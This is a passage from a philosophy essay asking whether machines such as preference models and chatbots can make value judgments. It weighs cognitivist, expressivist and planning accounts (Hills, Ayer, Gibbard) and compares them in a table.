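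These arguments may well show that people should hold designers responsible for what their machines do. They don't show that the machines made no judgment, because people also make judgments for which nobody holds them fully responsible. A six-year-old, for example, makes a value judgment when she complains that her brother's larger slice of cake is unfair. A historian who calls the emperor Nero cruel also makes one, though she can neither help nor harm him. Smith could reply that the historian still cares whether she is right about Nero, since she would be embarrassed to learn that her source was a forgery and would withdraw the claim. A machine could also check its sources and withdraw a claim, but Smith would say that it didn't care whether the claim was true.

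### Beliefs or attitudes?

How much understanding and caring matter depends on what sort of mental state a value judgment is. Cognitivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that they are more like desires. Expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, say that people who call an act wrong are expressing such an attitude, not describing the act. Some philosophers combine the cognitivist and non-cognitivist views. The same question arises for other value judgments, such as judgments of beauty.

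If value judgments are beliefs, a machine needs neither feelings nor motives to make one, unless it needs them to grasp the concepts involved. It needs a state that represents, for example, an act as wrong, and the judgment is good if it is accurate and has good grounds. It is hard to find out what a machine's state represents. When a preference model scores one letter above another, the score could represent that the letter is better, or only that people will choose it. Training adjusts the model to predict choices, and the model has a single output, so it can't treat the two claims differently. A chatbot can treat them differently by describing a practice as widely approved but wrong, as a reformer would, though it may be repeating what reformers have written.

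Sparks thinks a machine needs a sense of "good" that doesn't reduce to anything else in order to make value judgments. Someone who took "good" to mean "produces the most happiness" would be missing something, because people can always ask whether producing the most happiness is good. By this standard, a model whose score could only mean "people will prefer this" would not be making value judgments, however accurately it predicted what people prefer.

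Hills describes understanding to show that cognitivists can recognise two kinds of moral belief. Ordinary beliefs aim at knowledge, so people should revise them in response to reliable testimony. Others, which she calls "uliefs", aim at understanding, and people form them by working through the reasons. She allows that moral judgments can be either kind. If a machine has beliefs at all, it could therefore make moral judgments from testimony alone, though these would fall short of her ideal.

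If value judgments are attitudes, whether a machine can make them depends on which attitudes count and whether the machine has them. A. J. Ayer thought that moral statements express feelings. On his view, a machine that feels nothing can say "that was cruel" but can't make the judgment those words normally express. Allan Gibbard compares judging what one ought to do with planning what to do. A machine that made plans and kept to them might satisfy his account without feeling anything. A preference model would not, because it makes no plans.

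| What a value judgment is | Does a bare preference model make one? | Does a machine that gives reasons and acts on its evaluations? |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | Only if its score represents which letter is better, and not just which one people will choose | Under the same condition, which is easier to test |
| A plan | No | Possibly |
| A feeling | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
| Like a belief and a desire at once, with reflective distance | No | Only if it can question its own aims |

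Feeling is the hardest requirement for a machine to meet, but people don't always meet it either. A tired magistrate may judge the fortieth theft of the week to be wrong and feel nothing about it. A follower of Ayer can say that the magistrate is still disposed to feel disapproval, and would feel it if she were rested or if the thief had robbed her. This distinguishes her from a machine that can't feel. But such a machine may have other dispositions, for example to refuse to help a thief and to warn the victim. Ayer's follower would have to explain why a disposition to feel disapproval makes the magistrate's verdict a value judgment, when a disposition to act in these ways wouldn't make the machine's verdict one.
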